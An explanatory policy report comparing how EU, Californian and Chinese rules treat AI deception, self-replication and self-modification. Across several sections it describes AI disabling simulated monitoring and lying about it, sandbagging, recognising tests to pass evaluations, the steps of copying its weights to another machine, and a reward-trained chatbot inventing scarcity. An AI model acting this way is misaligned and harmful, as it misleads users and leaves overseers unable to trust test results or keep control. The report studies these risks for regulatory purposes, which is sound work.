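# How AI regulations address deception by AI and self-replicating systems

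## What deception, self-replication and self-modification mean in AI rules

Most rules on artificial intelligence concern what people do with it. A smaller, newer group concerns AI systems that might deceive people, copy themselves to other computers, or change themselves. These newer rules deal mainly with general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and place most duties on the provider, the company that builds a model or offers it as a service. The common worry behind these rules is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review advised by experts from more than 30 countries, uses this term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome,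 while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Legislators took up these behaviours between 2023 and 2025, somewhat ahead of the evidence. In 2023 the US Senate held hearings on AI, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, President Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties for models more advanced than any then in existence, and Britain hosted the first summit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) at Bletchley Park. The European Union passed its AI Act in May 2024. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, concluded from these events that governments would regulate frontier AI and that the open question was how. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the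 models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. By late 2025 the survey *AI Deception* (2025) described deception as a once speculative risk that had now been demonstrated. Testing before release was also becoming less dependable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use. The safeguards in place were mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into law.

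### Deceiving users and deceiving overseers

A common starting point is Park and colleagues' 2023 definition, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under which an AI system deceives when it systematically leads others to believe what is false "as a means to accomplish some outcome other than the truth". This can include flattery, bluffing, repeating common misinformation and cheating on tests. The phrase "as a means" creates a difficulty for anyone drafting a law because it implies a purpose. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found it unsettled whether models in deception experiments pursue goals or merely match patterns in artificial prompts. Bengio and colleagues define deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption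 about inner states, so an authority could apply their definition without first proving that a model intended anything.

Two quite different situations fit either definition.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman booking a hotel room that only one room is left when there are thirty, and she pays more than she otherwise would. This is deception of users, because the customer herself is misled and bears the cost.

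Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant, and its testers check whether it asks permission before deleting files. It asks every time during the tests because it detects that the files are dummies, but on customers' machines it deletes files without asking. This is deception of overseers, because the assistant misled the testers into approving a product that behaves differently from the one they examined. Uuk and colleagues divide such deception into deceptive alignment, where a model looks better behaved under test than it is, and sandbagging, where it performs below its true ability. Both depend on the model recognising the test, which models can now often do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

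Consumer law has long protected people like the hotel customer. There is a victim who can complain, a record of the conversation, and a product on sale, so a legislator can simply forbid the practice. But such a ban usually applies only once a product reaches the market. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that the EU's prohibition on deceptive techniques exempts research and development before that point. The exemption is reasonable because researchers have to build deceptive models in order to study them, but it also leaves testing outside the ban, and much of the deception of overseers happens during testing.

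A ban is a poor fit for AI that deceives its overseers. The party deceived is the provider, the same company that the law would punish, and nobody can obey an order not to be fooled. Legislators can instead require providers to look for signs of deception, design tests that a model is unlikely to recognise as tests, record the results, and tell an authority when something goes wrong. The law therefore tends to address this kind of deception through duties to assess and report. Such deception also matters for risks other than loss of control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* treats the deceiving of evaluators as something that worsens many other serious risks. For example, if a model deliberately underperforms on a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, a rule that relies on that test fails too, even though the provider may have followed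 every instruction.

### From weights to a running copy

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and afterwards they largely determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's filters, monitoring or permission.

Self-replication means that a model makes a working copy of itself, and keeps it running, without authorisation. It takes several steps:

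1. The model gains access to its own weights.
2. It moves a copy of them out of secure storage to another machine.
3. It starts the copy there, together with the software that lets it act.
4. The copy responds to requests.
5. The copy stays in operation and can repeat the process.

Self-exfiltration covers the first two steps only. A model could complete them and leave nothing behind but an idle file on a server.

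Researchers disagree about what counts as self-replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, count replication as successful once the copy answers requests, and treat the copy making another copy as a stricter test. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) requires that no human steps in and that the copy has the same functions as the original, so that it could replicate in turn. Uuk and colleagues divide the ability into exfiltration and adaptation, which means coping with the new environment. Bengio and colleagues use the loosest wording, which includes creating or maintaining "copies or variants".

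Whether a test result counts as self-replication can depend on the definition. Some of the models that Air and colleagues tested run only on their providers' servers and could not reach their own weights, so the researchers had them copy a different, freely downloadable model. This shows most of the skills involved, but it is not self-replication under a definition that requires a copy of the same system. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the agent in some runs fetched the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on. A duty to guard weights does little to prevent this, because the weights are already public.

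Rules may also differ in whether they target a model's ability or its inclination. Air and colleagues measured ability by instructing the models to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also separates the two. Success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years, but it found no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. A provider can measure ability fairly directly before release, but inclination is harder to measure because a model that recognises the test may not show it.

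Regulators care about replication because it makes an order to withdraw a model or switch it off harder to enforce. Such an order works only if the provider can reach the model. Once copies run on other people's machines, someone has to find and disable every one.

Self-modification, by contrast, means that a system changes its own weights, its code or the environment it operates in, or builds its successor. For example, an office assistant might edit the settings file that lists which folders it may open. There is still only one assistant, running on the company's own systems, but it is no longer the version the company checked. A rule against copying would not cover this change, and a rule requiring new tests after every change would not cover an identical copy outside the company's reach. The "variants" in Bengio and colleagues' definition involve both self-replication and self-modification.

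A Chinese clause on long-term risks names self-modification alongside deception and self-copying, but there is less research on how to measure it than the other two, so drafters have fewer existing tests to use. It does not appear separately among the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues reviewed or the seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control. It is also hard to decide what a rule should cover. Programmers already use AI to write software, including software for building AI, so a broad ban on systems that help to build their successors would prohibit ordinary engineering.

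### What force the different texts have

The texts that mention these behaviours range from acts of parliament to company web pages. How alarming a text sounds does not reliably indicate whether it is binding.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone within its scope; authorities or courts can impose penalties |
| Executive order | A president or government | Directs government agencies; reaches companies only through powers that statutes already grant |
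| Code of practice | Often experts working under a statute | Voluntary, but following it can help a company show that it meets the statute |
| National standard | A standards body | Mandatory or recommended; a recommended standard binds where a law or contract requires it |
| Technical document | A technical committee or agency | Sets out terms and methods; no legal force of its own |
| Guidance | A regulator, agency or research group | Explains a law or good practice; no penalty of its own |
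| Voluntary pledge | One or more companies | Rests on reputation, unless a law makes broken promises punishable |

Executive orders can be short-lived, as when President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. Companies' pledges on self-replication have been even easier to change, because the companies needed no one else's consent. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's safety policy at first included autonomous replication among the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also moved self-replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

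*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Ignoring its guidance does not in itself break any law or carry a penalty. The guidance covers sandbagging, harmful deception and loss of control, and it advises developers to set limits on acceptable risk and make explicit go/no-go decisions. It also quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present.

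Another limit of standards and technical documents is that they often describe a safety measure without stating when anyone must use it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote the catalogue of measures in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* this way so that others could paste the descriptions into standards and codes, but they call stating when a measure applies a crucial part of any regulation that people can act on. They note that in older branches of engineering, a safety team may be able to look up the acceptable limit in a standard that the legislator has approved, but they did not expect this to be possible for general-purpose AI.

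### Five questions to put to a rule

A concrete requirement is a rule that a provider can fail. Five questions show whether a text contains one:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What result counts as failure?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows from a breach?

No provider could break a hypothetical rule to "pay attention to self-replication". The rule doesn't specify who must comply, what counts as failure, who checks, or what the consequences are. A provider could claim to have complied after holding one meeting on the subject or after spending a year on tests. The rule may still be useful, because it puts the subject on the agenda and may prepare the way for a standard.

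A second invented rule reads, "do not release if the model completes more than X of Y replication tasks". If X is 10 and Y is 20, the company releasing the model must run the 20 tasks and cannot release the model if it completes 11 or more. This is far better, but it answers only three of the five questions. The rule includes no inspector or penalty, so the company tests its own model and can ignore the result.

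The part about failure needs more detail than it seems to. It must specify whether a model "completes" a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts or only if it succeeds the first time, and how to count runs in which it refuses to try. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy 12 times, which is 33% of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse but 15% of all 82 runs. Whether it met a 20% limit would therefore depend on how the rule treated refusals. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on the test, would also pass. The word "release" leaves another gap, because a model used only inside the company that built it has not been released but could still copy itself from there.

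Precise rules are not always the right choice. Schuett and colleagues contrast broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as a required testing protocol. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Because the risks are poorly understood and regulators lack expertise, Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles and move towards specific rules over time. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues consider it still difficult to say at what point a model becomes likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures, and the task-count rule needs that threshold.

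So a legislator may have good reason to leave the second and third questions loosely answered for a while, but the same argument does not justify leaving the fourth unanswered. Schuett and colleagues recommend principles on condition that regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and that governments urgently build the capacity for that monitoring.

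## Bans on deceptive techniques and duties to disclose AI

The European Union bans AI systems that deceive or manipulate people into harmful decisions. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to mark AI-generated content. California and China have disclosure rules too, mainly for companion chatbots.

### What the EU ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids companies to put certain AI systems on the market, put them into service or use them. A system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

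- It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies to providers and to deployers, the companies and public bodies that use an AI system in their work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and European Parliament amendments led to the wider wording.

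The Act does not define the techniques, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, describe them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique is meant to steer behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, often by exploiting a cognitive bias, and may work even on someone who notices it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do.

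Material distortion means more than a minor influence. To make an informed decision, a person needs to know the available options and the risks and benefits of each. The European Commission borrows its test from consumer law, under which an authority must show that the practice was capable of changing the decision of an average member of the group it targeted, but not that it actually changed a customer's mind. If a system tailors its messages so closely that an average person is a poor guide, the authority may instead look at the effect on a particular individual. This could matter for chatbots, because they adapt to each user.

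The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for significant harm. Authorities should consider the harm's severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Bruises or temporary discomfort would normally fall below the threshold, while injuries or a serious effect on someone's health would meet it. The threshold can be lower for children.

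### Deception that the provider did not intend

According to the European Commission, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the article. For example, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance at its intended task. The article's wording supports this reading, because it covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour.

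A chatbot that produces false information by accident ("hallucinates") may fall outside the ban. This is more likely if the provider has warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards, and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. An authority would also consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot meant to improve users' health pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban still applies if the provider took no suitable precautions and serious harm was likely.

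So an authority would mostly examine the provider's precautions, which is easier than establishing intent. Design documents and test results can show whether the provider looked for the problem.

### A chatbot that learns to invent scarcity

The hotel chatbot described earlier, which falsely claims that only one room is left, could have learned to do this without anyone programming it to. A software company might have trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded it for each completed booking. If the chatbot understated the number of rooms left in some practice conversations, and those conversations ended in a booking more often, the training would have led it to make the false claim more often.

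The software company has placed an AI system on the market, and the hotel is using it, so the ban could apply to either of them.

The chatbot also appears to use a deceptive technique, since it gives guests false information that influences their choice. The company might reply that this is only a hallucination, but the pattern of errors is some evidence against this. A chatbot that misread the booking system would sometimes report too many rooms, whereas this one nearly always reports too few, most often when a guest hesitates.

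Guests who wrongly believe that only one room is left may book at once instead of comparing prices. The company's training records would be useful evidence of distortion. The claim became common because it produced more bookings, which suggests that it changes decisions.

The ban probably does not apply, because the harm is too small. If each guest overpays by €40, few people would call the loss significant. Across 100,000 guests, the total is €4 million, and the European Commission does treat the number of people affected as relevant. But it also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so adding up many small losses would probably not be enough.

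Suppose the same company trains a chatbot to sell investments. The chatbot tells a retired man that only two places remain in a fund, and he invests €60,000, most of his savings, and loses it. The ban would probably apply in this case because, although the technique is the same, the harm is now clearly significant. If the chatbot targeted older people because they were easier to mislead, the authority would turn to Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

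The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards before release, which would be fairly easy in this example. The company could have the chatbot take the number of rooms directly from the booking system, check its claims against that number during testing, and withhold the reward for any booking that followed a false statement.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

Academic critics faulted early drafts of Article 5 as unclear and too weak, and the harm threshold is open to the same objection. Authorities must judge case by case whether harm is significant, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may build up slowly. Harm from causes that the provider could neither control nor foresee does not count, so if someone becomes depressed after months of using a companion app, the provider can point to other events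 in that person's life. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because a breach carries the Act's highest fines. Providers may therefore find it hard to know what is banned, and authorities may prefer to use a different law.

The main argument for the threshold is that it keeps the ban from covering ordinary persuasion. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Authorities can also act before anyone is harmed, because likely harm is enough. Consumer law, which has no such threshold, still covers smaller harms. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, including its availability, so the hotel chatbot's claim would be unlawful in the EU even if the AI Act did not cover it.

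This reply is good for sales but weaker outside commerce, because the directive covers only dealings between traders and consumers. If a campaign group's chatbot gives voters the wrong date for an election, the directive does not help them. The ban would also be difficult to use, because a person who misses a vote has not obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. Election law may cover the case, and providers of the most capable models must separately assess "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk.

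### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The disclosure duties in Article 50 apply regardless of harm. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are also non-binding, explain what counts as a proper notice. A chatbot can identify itself as an AI in its first message, and a telephone system can do so aloud. It is not enough to put the information in the terms and conditions, to call the system an "assistant", or to state that a website uses AI somewhere. One prominent notice is usually enough, but companion apps, services that children are likely to use, and systems that give financial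 or health advice will probably need to repeat it. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies. Most people know that chatbots exist, but that alone is not enough to exempt a chatbot on a shopping website.

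Providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, may not know in advance whom the agents will contact. The Commission wants providers to design agents to identify themselves as AI wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. It also wants an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so a provider could dispute this extra duty in court.

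Article 50(1) is close to a concrete requirement. It makes the provider responsible, and an inspector can find a missing notice by opening the chatbot. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and a breach can lead to a fine. The EU's AI Office also enforces it where the same company provides both the model and the system.

Telling users that they are dealing with an AI prevents only one kind of false belief. A hotel chatbot could disclose that it is an AI and then falsely claim that only one room is left. The European Commission says that a system that meets the disclosure duties may still be unlawful in other respects.

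### Marking what an AI produces

People also come across AI-generated material without using the system that made it, for instance when a friend forwards a fake photograph. Article 50(2) therefore requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Common methods include watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the content itself, and metadata, which is information attached to the file. Providers must also make sure that people outside the company have a way to detect the mark.

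The marking and detection methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' methods, as far as this is technically feasible. To be robust, a mark must survive both ordinary changes to a file and deliberate attempts to defeat it. The duty does not apply to standard editing or to changes that do not substantially alter the original. The European Commission also excludes source code, messages that pass only between machines, and an agent's intermediate reasoning.

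Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed only part of this. It came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records, just before the disclosure duties began to apply. The dates are now:

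| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking by generative systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm Paul, Weiss gives a further date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across different companies' systems (*EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*).

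A voluntary code, separate from the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, explains how to comply with the marking and labelling duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). If a company signs, authorities will focus on whether it follows the code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's.

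### How California and China differ

California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids anyone to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California while intending to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The law applies only if whoever uses the bot also aims to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under this law, so the hotel could avoid liability with a label. Even without a label, the hotel would probably not be liable at first, because nobody there knew about the false claims. General consumer law would still apply.

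California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

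China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and communication to interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 that required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI and not a person. Providers also had to remind users with a pop-up or similar notice at first use, at a new login and when the provider detected signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, they had to suggest a break. The draft also banned providers from inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". Unlike the EU ban, this prohibition did not require significant harm. The adopted text may differ from the draft on these details.

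The laws reflect different assumptions about what users know. The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, while California's companion chatbot law requires one for adults only if they could reasonably be misled. The Chinese draft required one in every case. Its reminders suggest that the regulator was also worried about users who know they are talking to a machine but become dependent on it.

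### Models that mislead only their developers

These rules all address effects on users, so they offer little protection when a model deceives its overseers. A coding assistant that asks permission before deleting files during tests, but not on customers' machines, can still meet Article 50(1) by telling both testers and customers that it is an AI.

The EU ban is less clear-cut. One of the European Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and pauses its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight, and says such a system "may be prohibited" if significant harm is reasonably likely.

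This example is difficult to fit to the wording of the ban, which requires that the deception distort someone's decision. The customers made no decision about their files. The distorted decision is most plausibly the tester's approval of the release, since the article also covers harm to "another person", in this case the customer. The Commission does not state this reasoning, and a court might not accept it. If a court did, the provider could be liable for releasing a model that had deceived the provider's own staff, depending largely on whether it should have foreseen the problem.

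Even on this generous reading, the ban does not cover a model that deceives its developer if the deception is not likely to cause significant harm. Suppose a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its hacking ability. No user has been deceived, and if the company is still testing the model before release, the Act's research and development exemption also applies. Neither the ban nor the disclosure duties would require the company to find out that the score was false.

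## China's warning about AI that deceives, copies or modifies itself

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a document numbered TC260-003. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The document names abilities of the AI itself, while the EU ban and the disclosure duties deal with deception through its effects on people.

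Companies use TC260-003 when they register a chatbot with the authorities, so its detailed requirements matter in practice. The warning matters much less, because registration doesn't involve testing a model for any of the three abilities, and the national standard that followed in 2025 omits the warning. Chinese regulators have since returned to the subject in other documents, most recently in guidelines on AI agents.

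### What the warning requires

The warning is in chapter 4, the general provisions, of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), service providers "shall" pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and be careful with any system that "may have the ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". The same sentence covers the risk that people use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

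The warning in TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) is grammatically an obligation. "Shall" is an accurate translation of the Chinese verb 应 (*ying*), which marks a requirement. According to a note in chapter 9, recommended provisions use 宜 (*yi*), or "should".

It is much harder to tell what a provider must do to meet the warning. Like the hypothetical rule to "pay attention to self-replication", it sets no minimum, so an official would have no basis for faulting a company that only sent its engineers a memo about long-term risks.

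The warning is also broad. "Deceive humans" covers deceiving a provider's own testers and other overseers, as well as its customers. The warning applies to AI that may have these abilities, whether or not it is inclined to use them. This wording would be suitable for a test, because ability is easier to measure than inclination, but TC260 did not write one.

Only service providers have to comply. These are organisations or individuals that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, for example through an app or a programming interface. A laboratory that uses a model only internally is not a service provider.

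### How a company registers a chatbot

TC260-003 is a technical document with no legal force of its own. Its practical weight comes from the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, binding rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other state bodies issued in July 2023. Companies must file certain public services with the regulator, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. As part of the filing, a company assesses its service under chapter 9 of TC260-003 and submits a report:

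1. The company builds its own banks of test questions and a library of keywords.
2. It tests samples of its training data and of the model's answers, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
3. For each provision in chapters 5 to 8, it records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons.
4. It concludes that the service meets the requirements fully, partly or not at all.
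5. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the legal review sign the report.

Chapter 4 is not one of the chapters that receive a result, so a company can report that it meets the requirements in full without mentioning deception, self-replication or self-modification. The authorities may also use TC260-003 as a reference when they judge a service. An official could therefore still ask what the company has done about long-term risks, but would have no criteria for judging the answer.

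### What the assessment measures

An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 risks, all concerning the training data or the content a model generates. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, including privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

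The main tests have numerical pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
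| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

The three ways of checking answers are by hand, by keyword and with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The questions come from the company's own bank, which should hold at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. TC260 recommends updating the bank at least once a month. The answers must be the model's raw output, before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by adding a good filter to a bad model.

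The list covers some deception of users. The hotel chatbot that falsely claims rooms are scarce might be spreading false and harmful information or violating business ethics, which are both listed risks. A tester might miss this, though, because the chatbot makes the claim mostly when a guest hesitates, and a single test question is unlikely to reproduce that.

The 31 risks do not include a model misleading its testers, copying its weights or changing its own code. A question bank is also a poor way to test for copying, because a model's answers would show little about whether it could take the actions on a computer needed to copy itself.

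### The national standard leaves the warning out

In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a note in CSET's translation, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the drafters worked from TC260-003. The "T" in the number marks it as a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. It is still likely to matter to them because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process.

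*Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (SAMR and SAC, 2025) has no chapter of general provisions, and its full Chinese text does not mention AI that deceives humans, replicates itself or modifies itself. It also omits the warning about malware and weapons. The standard does not state that it withdraws TC260-003, so both warnings may formally remain in effect, but companies that follow the newer text will not see them.

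The standard doesn't explain the omission. It is unlikely to be an oversight, because Yao Xiangzhen and Hao Chunliang are listed near the top of the drafters of both documents. Fudan University, whose researchers ran experiments on self-replication, also helped draft both.

The document's format is a more likely explanation for the omission. One appendix sets out how to check each requirement, what result to expect and when to judge a service non-compliant, and such an entry would be difficult to write for "exercise caution". The drafters also cut several other provisions, including the assessment of chip supply and the requirement that any third-party foundation model be on file with the regulator. They may have cut the warning only to tidy the document. If so, the omission is weak evidence of how seriously they took the risk.

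Some of the standard's requirements could still help indirectly. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model that behaves well until it detects a real customer works in a similar way, so a company could extend its backdoor checks to look for this. The standard does not require this extension, and an assessor checks only that the company has a method for finding and handling backdoors and keeps records of using it.

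Companies must also keep the environment where they train models separate from the one where the models run. This could make it harder for a running model to tamper with its successor. It would do less to prevent copying, because the environment where a model runs has to contain its weights.

The company must repeat its safety assessment after an important update. This rule might cover a system that modifies itself, but only if someone notices the change and decides that it counts as an update. If an AI office assistant edits the file that lists which folders it may open, the company may not know it has something to assess.

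### How a deceptive model could pass

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 questions. The national standard keeps the 90% pass mark, so up to 100 answers can contain one of the listed risks. The testers find these risks in 70 answers, so the chatbot passes with 93%. It also passes the two refusal tests, refusing 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse (about 97%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%).

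Now suppose the chatbot has learned to recognise test questions, which tend to be short and blunt, with no earlier conversation. It answers them more carefully than it answers customers, and only 80% of its answers to customers are free of the listed risks. The testers still record 93% because they never see those answers. If the chatbot had not deceived the testers in this way, it would have scored about 80% and failed.

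A higher pass mark would not solve this. If the company needed 99%, it could train the chatbot until its test answers were nearly perfect, but its answers to customers might not improve. The company would learn more by asking the same questions once in a form that looks like a test and once in a form that resembles a real conversation, then comparing the scores. A large gap would be a reason to investigate. Neither TC260-003 nor the national standard requires this comparison.

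The standard does provide some protection after release. Companies must monitor their services regularly, employ enough people to do it and correct the problems they find. The staff would probably notice if one answer in five contained a listed risk. They are less likely to notice that a model underperformed on a test of its hacking ability, because ordinary customer conversations would give them little reason to suspect it.

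Even the tests in the standard may be difficult to enforce. CSET considers it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Later documents on loss of control

The concern reappeared in several later documents, which differ greatly in their legal force:

| Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
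| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Guidance |
| Frontier risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Statute, but its article on AI sets tasks for the state |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy |
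| National standard on AI agent safety | Being drafted in September 2026 | Mandatory once in force |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) appeared about six months after the warning and is meant to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. The framework describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. It presents this only as a possibility that cannot be ruled out, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

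TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them. Its loss-of-control scenario now begins with a sudden "leap" in the AI's intelligence. "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" also became one of the framework's governing principles. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

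In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe version 2.0 as a standards roadmap and read it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control. A roadmap can show companies which standards may come next, but it does not bind them.

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table. Lawmakers amended it in October 2025 to add an article on AI that directs the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk assessment and supervision. The article does not mention deception or self-replication and gives providers no new duty to test for them. It could still help regulators justify more specific rules.

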